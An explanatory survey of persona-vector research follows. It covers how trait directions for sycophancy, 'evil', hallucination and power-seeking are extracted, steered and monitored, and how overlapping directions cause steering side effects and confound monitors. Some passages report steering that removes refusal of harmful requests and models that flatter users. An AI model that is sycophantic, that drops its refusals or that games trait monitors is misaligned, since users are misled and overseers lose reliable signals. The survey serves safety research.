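# Interference between correlated trait directions when language models are steered or monitored for several traits

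## How a trait becomes a direction that can be steered and monitored

Large language models have fairly stable dispositions, which people describe as character traits. A model can be humorous, prone to inventing facts, or sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Since 2025, a line of research has approximated such traits by directions in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes text. Steering adds a trait's direction to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. The trait can also be monitored by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction. Interference arises when someone works with several directions that overlap. Steering one trait may then change another, combined directions may cancel out or one may outweigh the others, and a monitor for one trait may react to a different one.

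Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* in July 2025. They call a trait direction a "persona vector". Many later papers reuse their procedure, some exactly and some with changes that matter when comparing results.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each activation is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a trait direction is an arrow in that space.

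A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (a small neural network) then processes each token on its own. Every layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. This makes steering possible, because anything a researcher adds to the stream at layer 20 remains there for later layers to read. It also makes steering imprecise, because the same stream carries facts, grammar, the topic of the conversation and everything else the model uses to predict its next word.

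### Extracting a direction

A capable language model first turns a short description of a trait into a scoring rubric and five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). For sycophancy, one prompt tells the model to agree with the user even if that makes its answer less accurate, and its partner tells the model to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The model under study then answers a fixed list of questions under each prompt. The original recipe has 20 questions, which gives 200 responses. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used 400 responses, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used 240 questions, which gave 2,400 responses per trait.

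A model instructed to be sycophantic may not give a sycophantic answer, so a second language model, the judge, scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Bhalla and colleagues keep responses that score at least 50 under the trait-inducing prompts or at most 50 under the opposed prompts, and discard refusals. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence, a rating of whether the response is sensible text.

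The researchers then run each surviving response through the model again and record the residual stream at every layer. They average over the tokens of the response and leave out the tokens of the system prompt and the question. Finally they average across responses and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \bar h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \bar h_\ell(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $N$ is the set of responses that do not, and $\bar h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of response $x$. The result $v_\ell$ is the trait direction at that layer.

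Because both sets answer the same questions, the subtraction removes most of the information about the topic. Any other average difference between the two sets remains in $v$. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer and less technical than the honest ones, $v$ includes warmth and a less technical style along with sycophancy.

The procedure fails when a model will not produce the trait on request. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract a direction for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model refused whenever the word appeared in the system prompt, so the set $P$ stayed empty, and they had to use a direction from a fine-tuned variant instead. Bhalla and colleagues used the unfiltered responses for any trait with fewer than five responses left on either side after filtering, which happened only for "evil". The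 "evil" directions in two papers may therefore be rather different.

Some choices in the recipe seem to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) changed the model that writes the opposed prompts, and the resulting directions still worked on Llama-3-8B, even with small open-source prompt writers. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) departs further from the recipe by using 200 ready-made sentence pairs per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, instead of sampling responses. It reads the activation at the last token only and rescales the averaged difference to length one. This method is not guaranteed to find the same direction as averaging over whole responses.

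### Steering and monitoring

To steer, a researcher replaces the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h + \alpha v$$

at every token the model generates. The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive value pushes toward the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. The choice of layer comes from trial and error: on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, most studies steer "evil" and sycophancy at layer 20 and hallucination (inventing facts) at layer 16. Some steer at every layer at once.

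Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because the steering vectors are scaled differently, so a coefficient of 2 can mean a small change to the activations in one study and a large change in another. In the original recipe, $v$ keeps the length the subtraction gave it. *Persona Non Grata* sets the length to one, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, scale their steering vectors to the average length of the activations.

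Monitoring uses the same arrow but changes nothing in the model. The reading is the projection of the activation onto the direction,

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h \cdot v$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. A response has many tokens, so someone must also decide how to combine their readings. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages over the response, while Bhalla and colleagues take the highest reading of any token. The average can miss a short outburst. The maximum can hang on a single word.

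Lu and colleagues provide one of the better tests of how informative such a reading is. Their direction runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona, so it is broader than a single trait, but the arithmetic is the same. They recorded the projection for the first turn of 2,750 conversations in which the model played some role, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it has some predictive value but accounts for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Part of the remaining variation arises because a projection misses any difference perpendicular to its direction. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gives more harmful answers as a demon.

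Preventative steering adds $v$ during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and removes it once training ends. The usual explanation is that the added vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the model's weights less to produce it. However, *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found that the vector can make the training examples harder for the model to predict, which fits that explanation poorly.

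### Scoring the trait, and trouble with the judge

A projection measures only where the activations lie, so researchers use the judge again to check whether the model's text has changed. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) sample ten answers to each of 20 evaluation questions. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates all 200 answers from 0 to 100, and the average is the trait score.

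A second rating measures coherence, because a heavily steered model can stop producing usable text. Standard benchmarks do not detect this. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients where its free text was already incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the trait score can miss the problem too, since a model pushed too far toward playfulness can still be rated highly for playfulness when its output is degenerate. The two ratings therefore need to be read together.

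The papers define coherence differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) limits it to linguistic quality, meaning fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. Izawa and colleagues also include the absence of hallucinations. By their definition, steering toward hallucination should lower coherence even if every sentence is well formed.

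Grant and colleagues have done the most thorough check of the judge. They gave the same 3,200 responses to five judge configurations, which ranked the experimental conditions in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.968, but gave absolute scores that differed by up to 11 points. In a larger test, an open-weight judge re-scored 192,000 responses and significantly reversed none of 5,005 differences that the first judge had found significant. The five configurations agreed much less on coherence, where the share of responses scored below 50 ranged from 0.03 to 7.16 per cent. It therefore seems safe to trust rankings within one study, but not to compare absolute scores between papers.

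Language-model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people, and some of the checks against human ratings are limited. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with one human annotator on 50 outputs and found an agreement coefficient of about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. It also raises the concern that steering studies often use a single model both to write the outputs and to grade them. Zeng and colleagues come close to this, since gpt-oss-20b is both their judge and one of their two subjects, but they also compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in a neutral third model and found similar curves. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists self-preference among the documented biases of judge models, along with sensitivity to the order of answers and a preference for longer ones. The length bias may be fading, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge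 models and found almost none. However, it also found that judges that reliably repeat their own verdicts can be badly biased by the order of the answers. Order matters less in trait scoring, which mostly rates one answer at a time, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

That gap can matter more when several traits are involved. Suppose a judge rates any warm answer as somewhat sycophantic. Steering only warmth will then raise the measured sycophancy score, which will look like interference inside the model even though it comes from the rubric. Comparing judges would not reveal the error if they all make it. Because a judge also filters the responses used to extract the direction, the same error can also affect the direction itself.

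### When two directions overlap

The standard measure of overlap between two directions $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths. In 4,096 dimensions, two arrows drawn at random are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero.

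A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how steering one trait can change the monitor reading for another. Suppose the sycophancy direction is $a = (5, 0)$ and the humor direction is $b = (3, 4)$. Both have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so their cosine similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. For an activation $h = (1, 2)$, the humor monitor reads $(1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4)/5 = 2.2$. Steering toward sycophancy with a coefficient of 2 adds $2a$ to the activation, which becomes $(11, 2)$, and the humor reading becomes $(33 + 8)/5 = 8.2$. The humor reading rises by 6, which is the coefficient times the length of $a$ times the cosine similarity ($2 \times 5 \times 0.6$). If the humor direction were $(0, 5)$, perpendicular to $a$, the reading would be 2 both before and after steering.

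That calculation is exact for the reading at the steered layer. It does not show that the model becomes funnier, because later layers transform the activation in ways that no single cosine describes. Traits can still be linked in behavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training a model to answer more warmly also made it more sycophantic. With one direction, a researcher only has to check whether steering changes the trait and whether the projection tracks it. With several directions that are not perpendicular, the researcher also has to check how much the overlap explains the effects on other traits and their monitors, and whether removing it helps.

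## How much trait directions overlap, and why

A cosine similarity describes only one pair of directions, and 20 traits make 190 pairs, so some studies report a single number for the whole set. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, uses effective rank to compare three lists of traits across three families of models. Two of the lists come from personality testing: the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI, which sorts people along four opposed pairs such as thinking and feeling. Their directions had effective ranks of 97 to 99 per cent. The third list, an ad hoc collection of traits, had 85 per cent. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the list and much less on the model.

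### What effective rank measures

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions they span. Two almost parallel vectors have rank 2, just like two perpendicular ones, so rank doesn't measure overlap. Effective rank is a graded version that does. For $n$ directions, each scaled to length one, it is computed from the $n \times n$ matrix of their pairwise cosines. The matrix has $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which measure how much of the set lies along each of $n$ perpendicular axes. They always add up to $n$ because the matrix has ones on its diagonal. If the directions are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1, and the more the directions overlap, the more unequal the eigenvalues become.

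There are several ways to turn that inequality into a count. One common formula uses squares:

$$R_1 = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Another takes the square root of each eigenvalue, divides by the sum of the square roots to get shares $p_i$, and uses the entropy of the shares:

$$R_2 = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Both formulas give $n$ for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Dividing by $n$ gives a percentage.

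For two directions with cosine $c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. With the cosine of 0.6 from the earlier example of sycophancy and humor, they are 1.6 and 0.4. The first formula gives $4/(2.56 + 0.16) = 1.47$, or 74 per cent of the maximum of 2. The second uses the square roots, 1.265 and 0.632, which make up two thirds and one third of their sum. This gives an effective rank of 1.89, or 94 per cent of the maximum. A pair with a large overlap can therefore have an effective rank close to the maximum.

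The workshop paper's abstract does not specify a formula for effective rank, so its percentages are hard to interpret. If all ten pairs of Big Five directions had the same positive cosine, an effective rank of 97 per cent would mean a cosine of about 0.09 by the first formula and about 0.29 by the second. The paper describes the directions as "nearly orthogonal", which fits 0.09 much better than 0.29.

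The result also depends on the number of traits. If every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the first formula gives 96 per cent for five traits but 84 per cent for 20. Part of the gap between the psychological frameworks and the ad hoc list could therefore come from the number of traits in each.

The paper's conclusion is still plausible for the Big Five, because psychologists derived those traits by looking for a few dimensions that summarize many trait words. But Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that directions for the same traits share a low-rank subspace, meaning that they occupy fewer dimensions than there are traits. Even if the directions are close to perpendicular, this may help less than hoped, since the workshop paper also found that removing the remaining overlap barely changed behavior.

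### Overlaps among traits that matter for safety

The overlaps are larger among traits that safety researchers want to monitor. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. They read the activation at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything, instead of averaging over responses. The table shows the absolute value of the cosine for each of the 21 pairs of traits.

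| Model | Layer | Average cosine (absolute) | Largest cosine (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Random directions in spaces of this size would average about 0.01. The averages for Gemma and Qwen imply effective ranks of at most 48 per cent and 75 per cent respectively, by the first formula above.

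On average, the directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence (between −0.20 and −0.45, depending on the model). The directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence also tend to point the same way in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with average cosines of 0.21 to 0.37. In Qwen their average cosine is 0.007, so a researcher who studied only Qwen would miss this overlap.

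Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy direction with the six traits of HEXACO, a personality framework similar to the Big Five with an added honesty-humility trait. They used Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy lay closest to extraversion, rather than agreeableness, and overlapped little or not at all with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This fits the overlap between sycophancy and confidence in three of the models above. The results are preliminary, and Jain and colleagues want more varied examples to reduce the entanglement between directions.

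A literature search found no published cosine similarities among the directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the three traits that persona-vector studies steer most often. Anyone who has extracted these directions could compute the similarities in seconds.

### Traits that go together in text

One explanation for overlap is that the traits often occur together. In stories and ordinary conversation, kind people are usually also forgiving, and cruel people are usually also vengeful. Representing these traits in related ways can help a model predict such text.

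Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, tested whether the overlaps follow human impressions of personality. They took about 77 million ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave, and calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlates across 2,000 characters. They then extracted a direction for each scale from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and calculated how strongly each pair of directions correlates, which gives similar results to the cosine. This produced two tables of correlations between the same 385 traits, one from people's ratings and one from the model.

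Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two tables correlate at 0.77. Directions generally overlap for traits that people attribute to the same characters and oppose each other for traits that people treat as opposites. Near-synonyms could inflate the correlation, but it was still 0.71 after scales that people use almost interchangeably were grouped and every pair within a group was dropped.

The 385 directions also overlap heavily. Two perpendicular axes account for 59 per cent of the variation among them. The first, with 37 per cent, runs roughly from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the second, with 22 per cent, from cold to warm. With these shares, the first effective-rank formula gives at most 5.4 for all 385 directions. Such a set may contain five nearly perpendicular traits, but a long list will include many traits that lie along the same axis.

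The extraction method accounts for some of the match. To get usable responses for negative traits, Geng and colleagues told the model to play a character whom people had rated high or low on the scale. The same villain could therefore help define both "cruel" and "cunning", which would build the human pattern into the directions. When they repeated the extraction without character names, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 traits that worked with every version of the prompt, so most of the match remains without the names.

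The study covers only one model and can't show that co-occurrence in training text caused the overlaps. It does suggest that some of the overlap comes from what the traits mean. If warmth is part of what people mean by "forgiving", a forgiveness direction with all the warmth removed may no longer represent forgiveness.

### Contrast prompts that share more than the trait

Overlap can also come from the prompts that produce the two sets of responses. A prompt that asks for evil and a prompt that asks for invented facts both push a chat model away from its default behavior as a helpful assistant, while the opposed prompts keep it close to that default. Both subtractions therefore include the same general shift away from the assistant, along with the trait each one targets.

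Lu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared 240 trait directions in Qwen 3 32B with their assistant axis, which points from role-played characters toward the default assistant. The directions for traits such as "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" point toward the assistant, and those for "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" point away from it.

If two trait directions have cosines $p$ and $q$ with a shared axis and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap with the axis gives them a cosine of $p \times q$ with each other. For example, two traits that each have a cosine of −0.5 with the assistant axis will have a cosine of 0.25 with each other if they have nothing else in common.

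There is also weak evidence that the evil and hallucination directions overlap. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) breaks activations down into a large dictionary of learned features and lists the ten that align best with each persona vector. One feature appears in the lists for both evil and hallucination. The paper labels it as elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose and suggests that it may be a general role-playing feature. The evidence is weak because every alignment in the lists is below 0.4 and a shared feature does not give the cosine between the two directions.

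Some overlap comes from the wording of the prompts. Nghiem and colleagues instruct the model to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight" in one of their prompts opposed to power-seeking, so their power-seeking direction partly points away from corrigibility by construction. A negative cosine between the power-seeking and corrigibility directions would be expected whatever the model had learned about power and obedience.

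Steering vectors can overlap because of differences irrelevant to the traits they represent. *Who's asking?* (2024) compared vectors built from contrasting "Yes" and "No" answers. Vectors with "Yes" as the positive answer had higher cosine similarity with one another, regardless of what they were about. Averaging over free-form responses avoids that artifact, but not other consistent differences between the two sets of responses.

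These prompt effects can't explain all of the overlap. Geng and colleagues asked the model to play a character at both ends of each scale, so subtracting one end from the other should cancel much of any general departure from the assistant. Their directions still overlapped heavily, and in the pattern that human ratings predict. The assistant axis also seems to build on structure that models had already learned from human text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that Lu and colleagues steered base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Steering them toward the assistant end made them produce helpful human archetypes and agreeable traits.

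### One label for several behaviors

A single trait name can cover several behaviors that the model represents separately, and sycophancy is the best-studied case. The direction extracted for such a trait mixes these behaviors, so its overlap with another trait's direction depends on what went into the mixture.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it repeats a user's true claim. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is right. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the response is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

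The researchers built nine datasets of arithmetic problems and simple facts, varying the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. For each behavior, they subtracted the average activation of responses without it from the average of responses with it, in each dataset and at each layer. They then found the main direction common to all nine datasets for each behavior and compared these directions across the three behaviors.

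In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. Activations there vary mostly with whether the model agrees or disagrees, and hardly with whether the claim is true. The two directions begin to separate around layer 10. Their cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rises partway back from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise has a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer. The same structure appears in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B.

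Of the three behaviors, only the two kinds of agreement start out with similar directions. Praise has a nearly separate direction from the beginning and is easy to tell apart from the other two by layer 8.

The near-zero cosine at layer 25 does not mean that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose an activation contains a part $a$ that reflects whether the model agrees and a perpendicular part $t$ that reflects whether the user's claim is true. In a balanced dataset, the subtraction gives a direction proportional to $a - t$ for sycophantic agreement and $a + t$ for genuine agreement. Their cosine is

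$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}$$

When the language model has not yet computed whether the claim is true, $t$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. When $a$ and $t$ have the same length, the cosine is 0, although both directions still contain all of $a$. This simple model is not from the paper, but it reproduces the fall in cosine from 0.99 to 0.07. It also suggests that the separation may partly be a representation of truth, because the claims in one group are always false and those in the other are always true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

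The behaviors that an ordinary sycophancy direction captures probably depend on the questions used to extract it. In a later paper, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models praise users more than the situation warrants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9 per cent of its responses to moral reasoning but only 0.3 per cent of its responses to chemistry questions. A sycophancy direction extracted from conversations about moral dilemmas could therefore capture a good deal of praise, and one extracted from chemistry questions almost none. The two directions could then overlap with a warmth direction by quite different amounts.

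Something similar seems to hold for "evil". In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate versions are public. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of training. They then used GPT-4o to sort the responses the directions came from into narrower kinds of behavior, or facets. The facets of evil were harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Those of sycophancy were validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism, and accepting a questionable premise.

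Responses driven by a threatened ego or by ideals were rare throughout, as was emotional validation. The authors attribute this partly to their extraction prompts, which may draw out some facets more than others. Sadism became more common early in training, while avoiding direct criticism became less common. When they repeated the study on another model, Apertus-8B, sadism again became more common, but avoiding direct criticism did not become less common. These labels describe the texts used to build each direction, so they don't prove that the facets have separate directions inside the model as agreement and praise do. But they show that a direction called "evil" can come from different mixes of behaviors at different points in training.

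The same study plotted the trait directions on a two-dimensional map, where evil and impoliteness moved along parallel paths during training. The study suggests that the two traits may be intertwined. Because the map discards most of the original space, the cosine between the two directions still needs to be measured.

### How the cosine depends on layer, prompts and model

The overlap between two trait directions can depend heavily on the layer. The directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly the same at layer 5 but almost perpendicular at layer 25. The most relevant cosine is probably the one at the layer where someone steers or monitors, although later layers still transform whatever steering adds there.

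Even when the layer is fixed, an extracted direction is only an estimate. Nghiem and colleagues extracted each direction again from random subsets of three of the five prompts on each side. The new directions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the average fell to 0.88. Power-seeking was the least stable trait, with minimum cosines of 0.68 in Llama after subsampling and 0.65 in Qwen after paraphrasing.

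A cosine of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. If the original direction has a cosine of 0.30 with another trait, a 28-degree rotation could move that cosine anywhere from −0.19 to 0.72. These extremes are unlikely if the rotation is random, because in thousands of dimensions a random change is mostly unrelated to the other trait. The cosine would fall only to about 0.26. A systematic change is the larger danger. For instance, if the new wording makes both traits more dramatic or more hostile, it will pull their directions together.

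*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction extracted for a trait such as assertiveness also depends on the persona the model has adopted. These differences matched differences in how well the directions worked for steering and monitoring. An overlap measured in the default assistant may therefore not hold once a user asks the model to play a villain.

Two directions can also have a low cosine and still do similar things. The earliest directions in the pretraining study had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones for the same trait, yet directions from early in training could still steer the finished model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a sycophancy direction with directions for critical roles, which had 68 to 98 per cent as much effect on sycophancy. Their cosines with the sycophancy direction were all below 0.17 in absolute value.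 These cosines were zero or positive in Gemma and negative in Qwen, and the direction of steering that reduced sycophancy also flipped. For two further roles, "scientist" and "contrarian", steering toward the role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from it reduced sycophancy in Qwen. According to the paper, cosines this close to zero cannot explain the reversal.

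## What steering one trait does to other behaviors

The earlier example of sycophancy and humor follows a general rule. If $a$ and $b$ are trait directions of length one, adding $c$ times $a$ to an activation $h$ changes the projection onto $b$ to

$$(h + c\,a)\cdot b = h \cdot b + c\,\cos(a,b)$$

A push of 5 along $a$ therefore raises the reading on $b$ by 2 if their cosine is 0.4, and lowers it by 2 if their cosine is −0.4. The shift does not depend on $h$, so it is the same for every token and every prompt.

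Whether a shift of 2 is large depends on trait $b$. In the original recipe, the length of an unscaled trait direction equals the average gap, along that direction, between responses with the trait and responses without it. Steering $a$ moves the average response all the way from "without" to "with" if the gap for $b$ is 2, but only a tenth of the way if the gap is 20.

Two traits can therefore have unequal side effects on each other, even though the cosine between their directions is the same either way. Suppose a sycophancy direction has length 10, a humor direction has length 5, and their cosine is 0.4. Steering sycophancy with a coefficient of 1 raises the humor reading by 4, which is 80 per cent of the gap for humor. Steering humor with a coefficient of 1 raises the sycophancy reading by 2, which is 20 per cent of the gap for sycophancy.

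These changes in the activation produce a cross-trait side effect, meaning a change in one trait caused by steering another, only if the model's text changes along with the projection, which it often doesn't.

### Projections and behavior

*PERSONA* directly tests steering on two overlapping traits, nervousness and carelessness, whose directions have a correlation of 0.601. Steering with the nervousness direction alone changed the nervousness score and, to a smaller extent, the carelessness score. The paper concludes that steering "remains highly targeted", which is generous, because if the two traits have similar gaps, a smaller effect on carelessness is expected at any cosine below 1. At a cosine of 0.6, the shift along the carelessness direction would still be more than half of the intended shift.

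Even for the steered trait, a larger shift in the projection doesn't always raise the trait score. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including the Big Five traits, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Doubling the coefficient always doubles the shift in the projection, but the trait score typically rose at small coefficients, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

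Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, which makes side effects harder to measure because incoherent text will score low on many traits. If strong steering toward humor lowers a model's sycophancy score, the model may have become less sycophantic, or it may have stopped making sense.

Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviors with a larger gap between positive and negative examples are easier to steer. Across the 50 behaviors, the gap was effectively uncorrelated with the average trait score (−0.045). The paper describes the gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which of the two they tested.

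Steering along one direction can also change another trait's behavior substantially when the cosine between the two directions is small, as the critical-role directions showed for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which tested those directions, also cites a study in which a persona's agreeableness correlated with sycophancy at up to 0.87, whereas Jain and colleagues found the sycophancy direction closer to extraversion than to agreeableness. These results come from different experiments and may not conflict, but they suggest that the traits most correlated in behavior need not have the closest directions. Researchers can use cosines to choose pairs of traits to test, but they still have to test the behavior.

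### Side effects across many behaviors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest tests of this kind in *SteeringSafety*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less demographic bias. After each intervention, they tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior. They used five steering methods. Some add a direction to the activations, and others remove the part of the activations that lies along it.

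They call the side effects "entanglement" and measure them as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target area. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If four datasets change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the entanglement is 10 points, although the average change is only 5. The measure also treats improvements and deteriorations alike.

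The table shows entanglement in percentage points for each steering target, averaged across the three models. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction of change counts as better.

| Behavior measured | Steering to remove refusal | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
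| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing refusal has the largest side effects, especially on social behaviors such as sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human-like qualities, and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Models that lost their refusals generally became more sycophantic. Reasoning hardly changed under any intervention, so checking only a capability benchmark would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

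Refusal steering also changed its target far more than the other interventions did. Steering against hallucination had larger side effects than refusal steering per unit of intended change. For the two methods that worked best on refusal, the ratio of intended change to entanglement was between 4.6 and 9.7. For hallucination, the best ratio on any of the three models was 1.76, and several were negative because the steering made hallucination worse.

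The harmful side effects were generally larger than the beneficial ones. Of the 990 changes that Siu and colleagues classified, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up about half of the total but accounted for 84.3 per cent of the squared change. The main exception was that refusal steering mostly improved epistemic integrity, as measured by squared change. This category covers common misconceptions and whether a model distorts a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

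The side effects also varied by model. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 28 per cent to the left in one model and 25 per cent to the right in another. In an additional experiment, two methods made Llama-3.1-8B better at moral judgment but also increased its demographic bias and its tendency to state unsupported facts.

The side effects of steering against hallucination depend partly on the direction and how it is applied, even within one model. Two methods both made Llama-3.1-8B state fewer unsupported facts, but one made it contradict the text it was given more often and the other less often.

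All of these figures come from fairly gentle steering, because the benchmark by default discards any setting that changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering often had a larger effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resemble the target cases gave a better trade-off for refusal and hallucination but not for bias, and some side effects remained.

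Social behaviors show the largest side effects and are also among the hardest to measure. Each has only about 110 test prompts, and GPT-4o judges the answers. In earlier validation work, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on these behaviors averaged 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat these results as trends rather than precise measurements. The models also generated at most 64 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for a trait to show.

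The study measures sycophancy but never steers it, so it provides no evidence about what steering sycophancy does to other traits. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that the side effects come from superposition, but their experiments do not test this. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share dimensions.

### Preventative steering and refusal

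Preventative steering adds a trait direction during fine-tuning, so its side effects could differ from those of steering a finished model. Chen and Arditi recommended it because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method also preserves refusal.

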